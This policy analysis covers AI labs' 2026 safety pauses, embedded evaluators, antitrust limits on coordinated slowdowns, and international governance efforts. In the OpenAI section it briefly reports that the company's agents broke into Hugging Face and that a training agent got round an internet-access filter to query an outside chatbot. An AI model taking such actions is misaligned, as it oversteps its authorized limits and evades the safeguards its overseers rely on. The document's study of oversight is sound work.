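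Other conditional clauses work in the opposite direction, letting a developer loosen its rules if rivals are careless. A footnote in Anthropic's October 2024 policy allowed the company to lower its safeguards if a competitor reached a dangerous level of capability without equivalent protection. In April 2025, OpenAI added a similar clause to its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on catastrophic risk. Before using the clause, OpenAI would have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

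In a trade agreement, the threat of renewed tariffs helps to discourage cheating because the tariffs would hurt the country that cheated. The AI clauses lack that effect. If one developer releases a model without safeguards and OpenAI then relaxes its own, the first developer loses very little, and most of the extra danger falls on everyone else. The clauses protect a company from being the only careful one without giving other companies a reason to be careful.

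### What OpenAI held back in 2026

OpenAI's pauses in 2026 followed its own failures. After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, it stopped reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on the models it was preparing for release. Axios reported on August 18 that this pause had been set at two weeks. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company's largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold until August 28. OpenAI began releasing Astra six days later, with the model's most dangerous hacking abilities restricted.

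On September 20 an OpenAI agent in a training run got around a filter on internet access and sent queries to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run. The Press Trust of India reported that within days the company said it would also pause "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models until it was confident it had enough additional safeguards. Reuters then relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because in internal tests the model did not reliably stay within its authorized limits.

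These decisions were expensive for a company that earns its money from new models. ABC News reported that OpenAI had also put off going public in 2026 while it worked on safety, although it and Anthropic had been heading for potentially record-breaking offerings. But OpenAI had to repair its safeguards anyway, so at least by the measure Downs and colleagues proposed, its restraint was shallower than its length suggests.

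### What Anthropic held back in 2026

Before the summer's accidents, Anthropic had withheld its Mythos model from the public from February to June. The model was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Amodei later estimated that the delay probably lost the company "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", as quoted by Tech Trenches.

In his November essay, Amodei announced that pretraining of the next model, the first stage in which a model learns from large amounts of data, would start in January 2027 instead of November. Anthropic wanted to better protect the model's weights and improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it acts as people intend. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that no particular security incident prompted the delay, and that Anthropic would extend it if safety progress was unsatisfactory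 in January. Eadicicco's *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026) reports that the company was also pausing the general release of new advanced models until its classifiers, programs that detect attempts at misuse, improved.

Amodei called six weeks substantial because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. A company that leads by three months loses half its lead in a six-week delay. But a delay can be a large sacrifice for the company and still add little safety. METR, the nonprofit evaluator, estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. At that rate, even if all progress had stopped for six weeks, the other 46 weeks of the year would have produced about 1.8 times as much improvement as a full year at the old pace. METR's range for the speed-up was 1.3 to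 3 times, and even at the low end, the year's improvement would have been slightly greater than at the old pace. Progress did not actually stop for those six weeks, which is why Lifland's estimate of the effect was so small.

Under the second measure Amodei announced, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it in research meant to make future models more capable. Safety research is exempt. The rule slows recursive self-improvement slightly, and how much depends on how often new models arrive. Anthropic released major models on September 22 and November 9, about seven weeks apart. If it trained a frontier-advancing model every seven weeks, its capabilities researchers would have to use the previous one for two weeks out of every seven, losing only the difference between the two models during that time. A 90-day wait, the upper end of what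 Amodei wants Congress to require, would always keep them at least one model behind, because it is longer than the interval between models.

### Embedded evaluators

A promise to slow down is easier to trust if someone outside the company can confirm that it is being kept. In his September essay, Amodei described embedded evaluators as "the key step for verifiability" and compared them to the supervisors that regulators place inside large banks. The evaluators would have offices, access badges and company laptops. They would check that a company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both its training process and its finished models. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for other companies. Altman called it a "great idea" and said that OpenAI would do the same.

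By the end of November, Amodei had written that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators. thezvi agrees that the companies have let evaluators in but says they have less access than an employee would. Even a company with no misconduct to hide has trade secrets to protect, and giving outsiders wide access is expensive and annoying.

METR's study of Anthropic gives an idea of how much outsiders can learn under such conditions. The study began before the September pledge and ran from August 12 to October 29. METR's researchers reviewed internal data and interviewed staff. Their result was embarrassing for a company whose chief executive was calling for slower progress, and METR published it. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, so readers have to trust METR's account of the redacted material. Under this arrangement, an evaluator can raise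 an alarm but has no power to make the company stop.

### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. According to the Associated Press and Forbes, it provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board, and Trump said he would name someone to oversee it. He called it "morally binding", but it is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court. Amodei welcomed the accord for encouraging companies across the industry to take steps similar to embedded evaluators.

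The accord included companies that had not joined the September appeals, among them Nvidia, whose chief executive rejected the case for slowing down. That such a wide range of companies joined is also a reason to doubt that the accord requires much of them. Large public companies already have auditors and board committees, and a company could set up both for AI safety without delaying any model. The accord would be more demanding if the auditors reviewed decisions to train and release models and published their findings. Even then, a company that ignored an auditor would mostly risk embarrassment.

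### Can outsiders tell that a pause is real?

Tech Trenches makes the best case for skepticism about Anthropic's delay. Nobody outside the company had seen the original November date for pretraining or will see the work begin, and Anthropic decides when its security and alignment are good enough. Anthropic had also already disclosed a delay of "more than a month" among the risks to investors in the prospectus for its stock market listing, filed on October 26. Five weeks later, the essay presented the delay as leadership on safety. Meanwhile, Anthropic kept releasing products: Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's first essay, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 ten days before the company went public on November 19.

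The prospectus is also some of the best evidence that the delay happened. A company can face legal penalties for misleading investors in such a document, and for this reason Tech Trenches accepts that Anthropic did move something. The 15.9 percent rise in the share price on the day of the essay is weaker evidence. It suggests that investors didn't expect the delay to cost much, but a major index provider was adding the stock that day, which forced some funds to buy it regardless of the essay.

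The 14-day rule is harder to check. Someone would have to examine which computing jobs had used the new model and decide whether each was capabilities research or exempt safety research. The same experiment can easily be both, since a model that follows instructions more reliably is also more useful. Amodei suggests that an embedded evaluator could tell the two apart, but Tech Trenches notes that he doesn't say anyone is doing so.

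Anthropic replies to the complaint about products that it never promised to stop releasing them. "We called for pacing, not pausing," Dianne Penn, a head of product management there, told CNBC, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a critical and rather unreliable account. The reply is consistent with the September essay, in which Amodei wrote that pacing does not mean halting training or technical progress. But a company that promises only to go more slowly than it otherwise would can nearly always claim to have kept its promise, because nobody can observe the faster course.

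In OpenAI's November 30 essay, *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman promise to publish their models' progress on a technical measure called perplexity, even though this information is commercially sensitive. They also complain that OpenAI makes major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow comparable standards. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) quotes them as writing that the September pause had come at a "real competitive cost". Outsiders who want proof of a pause need much the same evidence as companies that want proof from each other, although a company may be more willing to show it to an auditor than to a competitor.

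### Two proposals for limits

Amodei and OpenAI both want safety requirements to become stricter as models become more capable. They differ about who should decide. Amodei's five principles are for a law that would apply to developers at or near the frontier:

- Developers would assess the risks before training a new frontier model or using it internally, and would publicly disclose serious incidents.
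- Government agencies, or organizations they license, would test the models. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Delays New AI Model Training To Boost Safety and Security* reports that authorities could block a release that posed an unacceptable risk.
- Every frontier developer would have to accept embedded evaluators.
- A developer would wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to build its successor, and a qualified agency could extend the wait. Amodei likens this to "a control rod" in a nuclear reactor, a comparison quoted by Gupta, in *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model*.
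- Models that reached certain levels of capability could not be trained or deployed without matching improvements in safety and security.

thezvi supports most of this but doubts that the first two principles have much force. Every serious developer already tests its models. A company determined to evade the rules could write a risk report that satisfies the law and says little, and he points out that Anthropic itself prepared a separate compliance document for California's law alongside its real safety policy. The last two principles would constrain companies much more, since they would forbid profitable work that is now legal.

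Anthropic's lobbying had been less ambitious than Amodei's November principles, under which an agency could block a model before a disaster was imminent. The draft bill that leaked in October would have let only the Commerce Department ask a federal judge to halt a model, according to Tech Trenches. The department would have had to show an imminent risk of more than a billion dollars in damage, or of more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. At least until someone writes the principles into a bill, Amodei's essay is better evidence of what he will say in public than of what Anthropic will accept in negotiations.

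Altman and Brockman proposed two principles. The first would limit how far superintelligence may exceed human abilities, though the limit could rise as safety methods improve and people become more capable. The second would require developers to demonstrate adequate safeguards before their models cross each new capability threshold. They argue that even an AI system that shared human values perfectly could slip out of control if people could no longer understand its decisions. They want the first threshold to depend on monitorability, or whether people can still follow what a model is doing. They write that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that gives up human control of the future.

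They suggest using perplexity alongside other tests to set the thresholds. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next word of a text. If the model gives the words that actually follow an average probability of one in ten (using the geometric mean), its perplexity is ten, as if it were choosing among ten equally likely words. Lower perplexity means better prediction, and a decline across generations of models is a rough sign of growing general ability.

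The measure has serious weaknesses as a legal or contractual limit. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, conceded that its scores are hard to compare between laboratories and that it misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI calculates its figures on its own internal code, so nobody else can reproduce them. Perplexity also doesn't show how a model compares with a person. Shlegeris and colleagues found in 2022 that even small language models predicted text better than people did, though those models were far from superintelligent. Someone would still have to decide which score corresponds to which danger.

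OpenAI's position on who should make the rules seems to have shifted. In June The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) quoted the company as saying that democratic governments, "not private companies acting alone", must ultimately determine them. The November essay relies on standards agreed between laboratories, and does not specify where the first limit would lie or who would check it. Altman called the proposal "a high-level idea" and said its details would matter a lot. Amodei welcomed the perplexity figures as a step toward a common measure of capability, so the two proposals could be combined. A law could require safeguards at each threshold, and the companies could help work out how to measure capability.

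### Why antitrust law makes a joint slowdown difficult

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law against cartels, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits for competition against the harm. They condemn a few kinds, including agreements to limit output, without hearing any justification. A court could easily see a joint pause by AI companies as an agreement to limit output.

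Arguing that a pause is needed for safety may not protect AI companies from antitrust law if they agree to one. In a 1978 case, an association of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous work. The Supreme Court rejected the defense because Congress had already decided, in the Sherman Act, that competition is good. Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic to a pause that prevents a catastrophe, since the people at risk are mostly not the companies' customers. But a company's lawyers also have to consider the years of litigation before a court rules. Private plaintiffs can claim triple damages, and state attorneys general can sue even if federal officials approve of the arrangement.

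How much legal risk a pause carries depends on its design. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed a scheme in 2023 that they called coordinated pausing. Developers, or outside evaluators, test frontier models for dangerous capabilities. When a model fails, its developer pauses work on it and notifies the others, which pause work on similar models. They study the problem and reduce the danger, and resume once the models meet agreed safety thresholds. The scheme can take four forms:

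- Each company decides for itself whether to pause, under public pressure. Felstead considers this legally safe, because there is no agreement.
- The companies sign a contract to pause together. This is the riskiest form and might be illegal automatically.
- Each company signs a separate contract with the same auditor, which runs the tests and triggers the pauses. This is easier to defend, although one company's failed test would still restrict another company's output.
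- A law requires them to pause. Obeying a law is not a conspiracy, so most of the problem disappears.

A firm commitment, a duty to notify rivals, inspections and consequences for cheating would make a pause trustworthy, but they also create legal risk because they help to prove that competitors had an agreement. This is a serious difficulty for companies in an assurance game, where each is willing to stop if it believes the others will, since the legally safe version of a pause gives them the least reason to trust each other to stop.

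Sharing safety information carries much less antitrust risk than agreeing on the pace of development. Federal agencies said in 2014 that companies could normally exchange technical information about cyberattacks without breaking antitrust law. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* suggests the same approach could cover reports of incidents and weaknesses in AI models, but not necessarily talks about release dates or the pace of development. Much of the public argument in September 2026 blurred this difference. OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, said the company had been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for weeks and saw no need for a waiver to talk about it, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. Altman agreed that no exemption was needed to begin, while Amodei asked for "a narrow waiver" for certain safety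 conversations. These statements are compatible as long as the companies don't agree to delay development or releases.

Officials have shown little enthusiasm for an antitrust exemption. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies had asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption covering a coordinated slowdown, which goes beyond the narrow waiver in Amodei's essay. Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission, said everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that seek an exemption and new regulation at the same time, since the combination could shield them from competitors. Stanley Woodward, who heads antitrust enforcement at the Justice Department, was more welcoming and offered to meet any laboratory with a specific concern. His department was reportedly considering new guidance.

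Most of the proposed remedies are modest. The two agencies could replace their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors, which they withdrew in December 2024. Ferguson voted against withdrawing them, so he may be open to new ones. Companies could also ask the Justice Department for a business review letter stating whether it intends to challenge a specific plan. Antitrust experts polled for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) mostly favored guidance of this kind and opposed an exemption, partly because industries have often used safety as a pretext for standards that exclude competitors. However, guidance doesn't bind courts or stop private lawsuits.

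Congress could do more. An existing law protects joint research ventures from automatic condemnation and triple damages, but it excludes agreements to restrict output. Felstead suggests amending it to allow temporary, reviewable restrictions when a model shows a specific danger. An exemption modeled on the 2015 cybersecurity information-sharing law would be easier to write, but it would protect only the exchange of warnings, not a joint delay. A law requiring a waiting period, as Amodei proposes, would avoid the antitrust problem for American companies. Until Congress passes one, Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* suggests that companies will face less legal risk if they invest jointly in safety research while each sets its own timetable.

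### How much was joint

The table rates the companies' measures on the five-step scale, where 2 is exchange of information, 3 is a voluntary commitment, 4 is a commitment that outsiders can check, and 5 is a binding limit with penalties. Because the scale is meant for agreements, a unilateral measure gets the rating it would have if rivals had agreed to it on the same terms.

| Measure | Date | Joint or unilateral | Step | Effect on models |
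|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments | July 2023 | Joint | 3 | Testing before release; no limit on development |
| Seoul commitments | May 2024 | Joint | 3 | A promise to stop at thresholds each company sets |
| Frontier Model Forum agreement | March 2025 | Joint | 2 | None directly |
| OpenAI-Anthropic tests | Summer 2025 | Joint | 2 | None promised; the models were already public |
| OpenAI's pauses and shelved release | August to October 2026 | Unilateral | 3 | Delayed training and one release |
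| Embedded evaluators | From September 2026 | Anthropic first, then a matching pledge from OpenAI | 3, approaching 4 | None directly |
| White House accord | September 2026 | Joint | 3 | No delay required |
| Anthropic's pretraining delay | November 2026 to January 2027 | Unilateral | 3 | Delays one model by at least six weeks |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait | Announced November 2026 | Unilateral | 3 | Delays the use of new models in capabilities research |
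| Amodei's proposed law | Not enacted | Would bind all US frontier developers | 5, if it had penalties | Could block or delay models |
| OpenAI's proposed standards | Not agreed | Would be joint | 3 as described | Would cap capability at successive thresholds |

The measures that clearly delayed a model in 2026 were unilateral, while the joint ones left every company free to keep its own schedule. The Seoul commitments could have been an exception, but no company is known to have stopped work because a model crossed a threshold the company had set under them. Antitrust law partly explains this, since it discourages companies from agreeing to delay their models. It doesn't explain why the joint promises have required so little in other ways. For example, companies could legally have accepted stricter outside checks on their own conduct without agreeing on the speed of development.

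The pledges on evaluators come closest to rivals adjusting to each other. Anthropic made its pledge first and OpenAI matched it within days. Amodei would call this a "race to the top", in which a company adopts a good practice and competition for staff and customers pushes others to copy it. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice persuaded them to choose Anthropic, and says those companies then take more interest in it. This may be an effective way to spread practices that require little sacrifice, since rivals gain by copying something that attracts engineers. It works much less well for slowing down, because a rival may gain more by pressing ahead when another company slows down. thezvi adds that Anthropic has to stay near the front to have this influence, which encourages everyone else to race too.

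Google is another problem for any limit that depends on OpenAI and Anthropic alone. It signed the White House accord, and Demis Hassabis supported Amodei's September essay. But by Freedom Bunker's count, Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and November 18, while Anthropic was delaying its next training run. If Anthropic starts pretraining in January regardless of what OpenAI and Google do, the delay will have been entirely its own decision. If it instead extended the delay only for as long as they also waited, that would be the first joint limit on a frontier model.

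## Whether governments have gone beyond declarations

AI companies that agree to slow down together risk breaking antitrust law. A government could order them to slow down, but none has. Since 2023, governments have instead held four AI summits, set up institutes that test models, commissioned two scientific assessments and founded a new international organization. The European Union's AI Act is the only cross-border measure that imposes binding requirements on frontier developers, and the EU adopted it without any promise from the United States or China.

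### Four summits

Britain started a series of international AI summits at Bletchley Park in November 2023, and South Korea, France and India hosted the next three. Each summit ended with a statement that governments could choose to endorse.

| Summit | Who endorsed the text | United States, Britain and China | Wording on catastrophic risk | Obligations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | All three endorsed it | "Serious, even catastrophic, harm" | None; a promise to study the risks together and meet again |
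| Seoul, May 2024 | 10 countries and the EU (leaders' text); 27 countries and the EU (ministers' text) | The United States and Britain endorsed both; China attended the ministers' session but endorsed neither | "Severe risks", including help with chemical or biological weapons and AI that evades human oversight | None binding; ministers planned to propose shared risk thresholds before the Paris summit |
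| Paris, February 2025 | About 60 countries and organizations | China endorsed it; the United States and Britain declined | Safety in general terms; no mention of catastrophe | None |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | 88 countries and organizations in the first count | All three endorsed it | "Secure, trustworthy and robust" AI; no mention of catastrophe | None; a list of voluntary projects |

The ministers in Seoul came closest to setting a real limit. They wanted to agree on the level of capability at which a model would pose severe risks without extra safeguards. Companies at the same summit promised to set such thresholds for themselves, but a common government threshold would have been much harder to evade. Neither the Paris statement nor the New Delhi declaration contained any thresholds.

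Participation widened while the summit texts stopped mentioning catastrophe. The larger number of signatories may be part of the reason, since the Seoul texts had fewer supporters but more detail. But the United States and China both accepted the strongest wording of the series at Bletchley, and two other changes probably mattered more. The French and Indian hosts cared more about investment, jobs and access to AI, and the United States had a new president. Vice President JD Vance told the Paris summit that the future of AI would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety". The United States and Britain both declined to sign in Paris, but the British government complained that the text was too vague about global governance and national security.

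At the New Delhi summit, Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said the United States totally rejected global governance of AI. The United States still endorsed the summit's declaration, which suggests that the declaration required little.

Wider participation did shift priorities, though. Organizers collected more than 1,500 written submissions before a UN meeting in July 2026. Governments were the only group to put building their own AI capacity first, while most other groups put safety first, according to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026). Most governments have no frontier developer to regulate, and they worry at least as much about being left without the technology as about it getting out of control.

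### The safety institutes

Britain launched its AI Safety Institute on the last day of the Bletchley summit to test advanced models before and after release. Until then, governments had mostly relied on developers to tell them what new models could do. The institute's original remit, set out in the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, ranged from bias and misinformation to "the most unlikely but extreme risk" of people losing control of AI completely.

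In February 2025, British ministers renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and narrowed its remit, dropping bias and freedom of speech but keeping extreme risks. Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, wrote to Parliament that year that the government had to consider dangers from the models themselves as well as from people who misuse them.

The US AI Safety Institute has changed its name twice. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and by October 2026 it was the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* reports that an associated consortium of about 280 organizations also dropped "safety" from its name but kept working groups on risk and on chemical and biological security.

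Testing continued under the new names. In May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI and said it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. Developers often supply a version with weakened or removed safeguards so that evaluators can see what the model can do. The center also assesses "the state of international AI competition", which Bletchley's organizers did not have in mind as an aim.

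The center has been short of money, and its leadership has been unstable. It gets about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of the British institute's budget, according to ABC News' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). The center's director resigned after three months, Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?* (2026) reports. In October the administration was planning to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House, according to a report cited in CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*.

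Neither institute can block a release, and both depend on developers for access to models. A presidential order of June 2026 invites American developers to give the government up to 30 days' access to their most powerful models before release, but Tanner and colleagues note that it expressly rules out any licensing requirement. In September the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the British institute. According to LBC's *PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’*, the government replied that the institute still worked closely with Anthropic and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra only a week earlier.

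Ten members, including the United States, Britain, Japan, Kenya and the EU, formed an international network of AI safety institutes in 2024. They have run joint tests to find out why two teams can get different results from the same model, for instance because they phrase a task differently or translate it. In December 2025 the network dropped "safety" from its name and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

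The network is a real but modest form of cooperation, since its members adjust their methods so they can use one another's results. They haven't agreed on which results should stop a model's release. China is not a member, so the network mainly connects governments that already trusted one another.

### Two scientific assessments

Governments at Bletchley also commissioned what became the International AI Safety Report, a review of the evidence on what advanced AI can do, how it might cause harm and how well the safeguards work. Yoshua Bengio chairs it, about a hundred experts contribute, and some 30 countries, including China, nominate advisers. The report makes no policy recommendations, which helps governments with opposing policies support it. Even so, the United States, which backed the first full edition in January 2025, did not back the second, published in February 2026.

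The UN set up something similar with wider membership. In August 2025 the General Assembly agreed by consensus to create a scientific panel of 40 experts and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance open to all 193 member states. The Assembly approved the panel's members in February 2026 by 117 votes to two, with the United States and Paraguay voting against. An American diplomat called the panel "a significant overreach" of the UN's mandate. Two years earlier the United States had sponsored the Assembly's first resolution on AI.

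American officials took part in the Dialogue's first session, in Geneva in July 2026, where a White House adviser spoke about AI adoption, economic growth and liberty. Tanner and colleagues describe this as participation at "the working level", well below the rank of minister.

Bengio also co-chairs the UN panel, with the journalist Maria Ressa. Its first report found that the length of software tasks AI agents can handle doubles every four to seven months, while reliable methods of controlling the agents lag behind. It also estimated that the United States has about 75 percent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China about 15 percent. This limits what the UN's 193 members can achieve as equals, because the United States and China could restrict about nine-tenths of that capacity by themselves, and the other 191 could restrict very little without them.

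The co-chairs declined to recommend policies because they thought that would politicize the evidence, and the safety report doesn't recommend any either. Governments are supposed to discuss how to respond to the evidence at the Dialogue. The panel has a three-year mandate, but the Dialogue has only one more session scheduled, in New York in May 2027.

### China's new organization

China is building an institution of its own. Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025, and a year later 29 countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai, where the organization will have its headquarters. They included Russia, Brazil, Belarus, Cuba, 10 African countries and 12 Asian ones, according to Reuters' *Twenty-nine countries sign agreement to establish global AI cooperation body*. By mid-August it had 38 founders, none from the G7 or the EU. China's legislature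 ratified the agreement on November 6, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026), and a Foreign Ministry spokesman said China was the first to do so.

WAICO rests on a treaty, so in form it goes further than any of the summits. Anna Sytnik, a Russian adviser on the BRICS group of emerging economies, describes its terms in Kommersant's *Интеллектуальное большинство*. Each member has one vote in the governing council, which decides by consensus if possible and otherwise by a two-thirds majority. The organization deals only with civilian AI. Members settle disputes by consultation, with no compulsory arbitration. WAICO has no permanent body of independent experts and no cap on the share of the budget a single donor may provide.

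The terms she describes would not limit what members build. The organization mainly helps countries use AI, through training, joint projects and common technical standards. China has promised 5,000 training places for developing countries and a weather-warning system for 30 of them. For a government with few AI specialists, such help may be worth far more than another declaration about catastrophe. *From Shanghai to the World* (2026), by CISS, a research center at Tsinghua University, praises WAICO for giving poorer countries a stronger voice. But Western and other experts at a meeting summarized by Tanner and colleagues described it as more an exercise in optics than a source of clear commitments.

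WAICO could also deepen the division between the United States and China. The United States has its own group, Pax Silica, which works on securing supplies of chips, minerals and other inputs for AI and had 24 signatories by the end of June 2026. Kazakhstan belongs to both WAICO and Pax Silica. Sytnik writes that the United States has drafted a warning that countries joining the Chinese system as well could lose their place in the American one. The warning was still a draft, but if the United States acts on it, governments will have to choose between the two before they discuss safety. Even the BRICS countries are split, with seven of the eleven in WAICO and India, Egypt, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates outside it.

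### A treaty with large exemptions

The Council of Europe, a human rights organization of 46 countries that is separate from the EU, drew up the first international treaty on AI meant to bind its parties. The Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence opened for signature in September 2024. The United States, Britain, Canada, Japan and the EU signed within six months, but China did not. The convention needs five ratifications to take effect, including three from Council of Europe members, and it received none in its first year.

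Parties must make sure that AI systems respect human rights, democracy and the rule of law throughout their use. They must have some way of assessing risks, and must consider whether to ban particular uses. But the exemptions cover much of what worries people about advanced AI:

- The convention does not apply to national defense.
- Governments need not apply it to activities that protect national security.
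- It mostly leaves out research and development until a system is tested or used in a way that could affect people's rights.
- Each government can decide whether to apply the convention's rules directly to private companies or to deal with them by "other appropriate measures".

A government could therefore ratify the convention and let a developer train any model it liked. The convention also sets no penalties, and parties report to one another on what they have done. It may still be useful against discriminatory or intrusive uses of AI, which were its drafters' main concern.

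### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act carries penalties. Its rules for general-purpose models, which can do many tasks, have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The developer of such a model must notify the Commission, test the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. If it doesn't, the Commission can fine it up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also order a model off the European market.

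A Code of Practice explains how to comply with the EU's AI Act and lists four systemic risks that developers must always consider: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Catastrophic risk disappeared from the summit texts at about the time it entered European regulation. Chatham House, a London foreign policy institute, calls the code contested, non-binding and vulnerable to political pressure. That is true, but the duties in the Act also apply to companies that don't sign the code, including Meta, which refused.

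In 2026 the EU postponed its rules for "high-risk" uses of AI, such as in hiring and credit, by 16 months. It did not postpone the duties that apply to the most capable models.

The EU's AI Act applies to American and Chinese developers because it regulates access to the European market. A company that trains a model in California and offers it in France must follow European rules for that model, just as a foreign carmaker must meet European standards for the cars it sells there. The company can avoid the rules by staying out of the EU, but it would lose a market of about 450 million people.

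Some of the Act's effects may also spread beyond Europe. When making one product is cheaper than making several, companies apply the strictest large market's rules everywhere, which the legal scholar Anu Bradford named the "Brussels effect". Testing whether a model can help make a biological weapon fits that description, since Europeans and Americans usually use the same model, but filtering the model's answers doesn't, because a developer can switch the filter off outside Europe. Chatham House finds that the Brussels effect has yet to appear in AI, but its evidence is mostly that other governments haven't copied the Act. Companies could change their testing worldwide even if no other government copied it.

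The 27 EU members made the EU AI Act together, but it is not an agreement between rivals, because the United States and China exchanged no commitments with the EU under it. Developers comply to avoid fines, whatever their competitors' governments do.

The Act also has a gap in its coverage of models used inside a company, where the recent warnings are most specific. Its duties apply to models that a company places on the European market. Its preamble excludes a model used only for internal processes, as long as those processes aren't essential to a product the company sells and don't affect people's rights. A developer that kept its best model in-house to automate AI research could argue that the Act didn't cover the model until it went on sale, by which time it might already have helped to build its successor.

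Enforcement will be difficult too. Chatham House points out that regulators mostly lack the staff and computing power to check a frontier model themselves, so they rely on what developers report or agree to show them.

### Britain's proposal

On November 30, 2026, the same day as Amodei's and OpenAI's essays, Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee that AI was at a "tipping point". He cited a letter he had asked the AI Security Institute to publish. The institute was "highly uncertain" but believed that AI's capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. It wrote that fully automated AI development had "come a lot closer in recent months". It also wrote that no reliable evidence showed today's safety methods would be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human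 control, calls for global action* (2026).

Britain takes over the presidency of the G20 in 2027, and Burnham wants its members to sign a "Manchester Compact" on AI at their summit that November. He proposed four guardrails, which Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out:

- AI does what people want, and people can tell when it goes wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about the risks they know of and quick to report incidents.
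- Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
- AI serves purposes such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

The second guardrail would amount to an exchange of information, and the third could produce commitments that outsiders can check. None of the four sets a limit on development, although a strict reading of the first would rule out any system that people couldn't reliably stop. How much the compact would require depends on details that don't exist yet. The institute is due to publish proposed international standards before the G20 meets in Miami in mid-December.

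Burnham acknowledged that the world couldn't wait for a summit a year away, and his own institute's measurements support him. ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* reports the institute's finding that the length of the cyber tasks AI can complete alone had been doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 was doubling every five months or less. At the five-month rate, those tasks would be more than five times as long by November 2027 as they were when he spoke.

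Britain is also asking for more abroad than it has done at home. Burnham's Labour Party won the 2024 election promising binding rules for the few companies that build the most powerful models. LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025) criticised the government for not having introduced a bill more than a year later. The bill that Burnham promised to pass in November 2026 deals with cybersecurity at essential services. A British law on frontier models would at least show other governments what the guardrails mean in practice.

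The main obstacle is the United States. Eleven days before Burnham spoke, Trump told leaders at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum in Shenzhen that his country opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI. Xi Jinping called there for the two countries to coordinate on preventing AI security risks and keeping the technology under human control. According to China's account of the meeting, Trump also called for cooperation on "super intelligence", but EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) found no specific safety mechanism in that account.

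The G20 works by consensus, and the United States has spent its own presidency moving the group in the opposite direction from Burnham. In September, a White House official said Washington would press members not to create new bodies to oversee AI (Stan, *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern AI*, 2026). The next day, G20 ministers meeting in North Carolina agreed on the "Carolina Principles", which call for investment in research, easier commercialization and the adoption of new technology. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *G20 Innovation Ministerial Concludes with Consensus Statement* (2026) lists six themes for the ministers' statement, none of which is catastrophic risk.

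A compact is still possible because much of what Burnham wants resembles voluntary arrangements the United States already accepts. CAISSI tests unreleased models, the White House accord provides for outside auditors, and Washington has agreed to exchange warnings of incidents with Beijing. Trump could sign a text praising such arrangements without changing his policy, but the resulting compact, though broad, would require almost no change from its signatories. To get more, Britain would need the United States to give someone outside the country a say in whether American companies are being careful.

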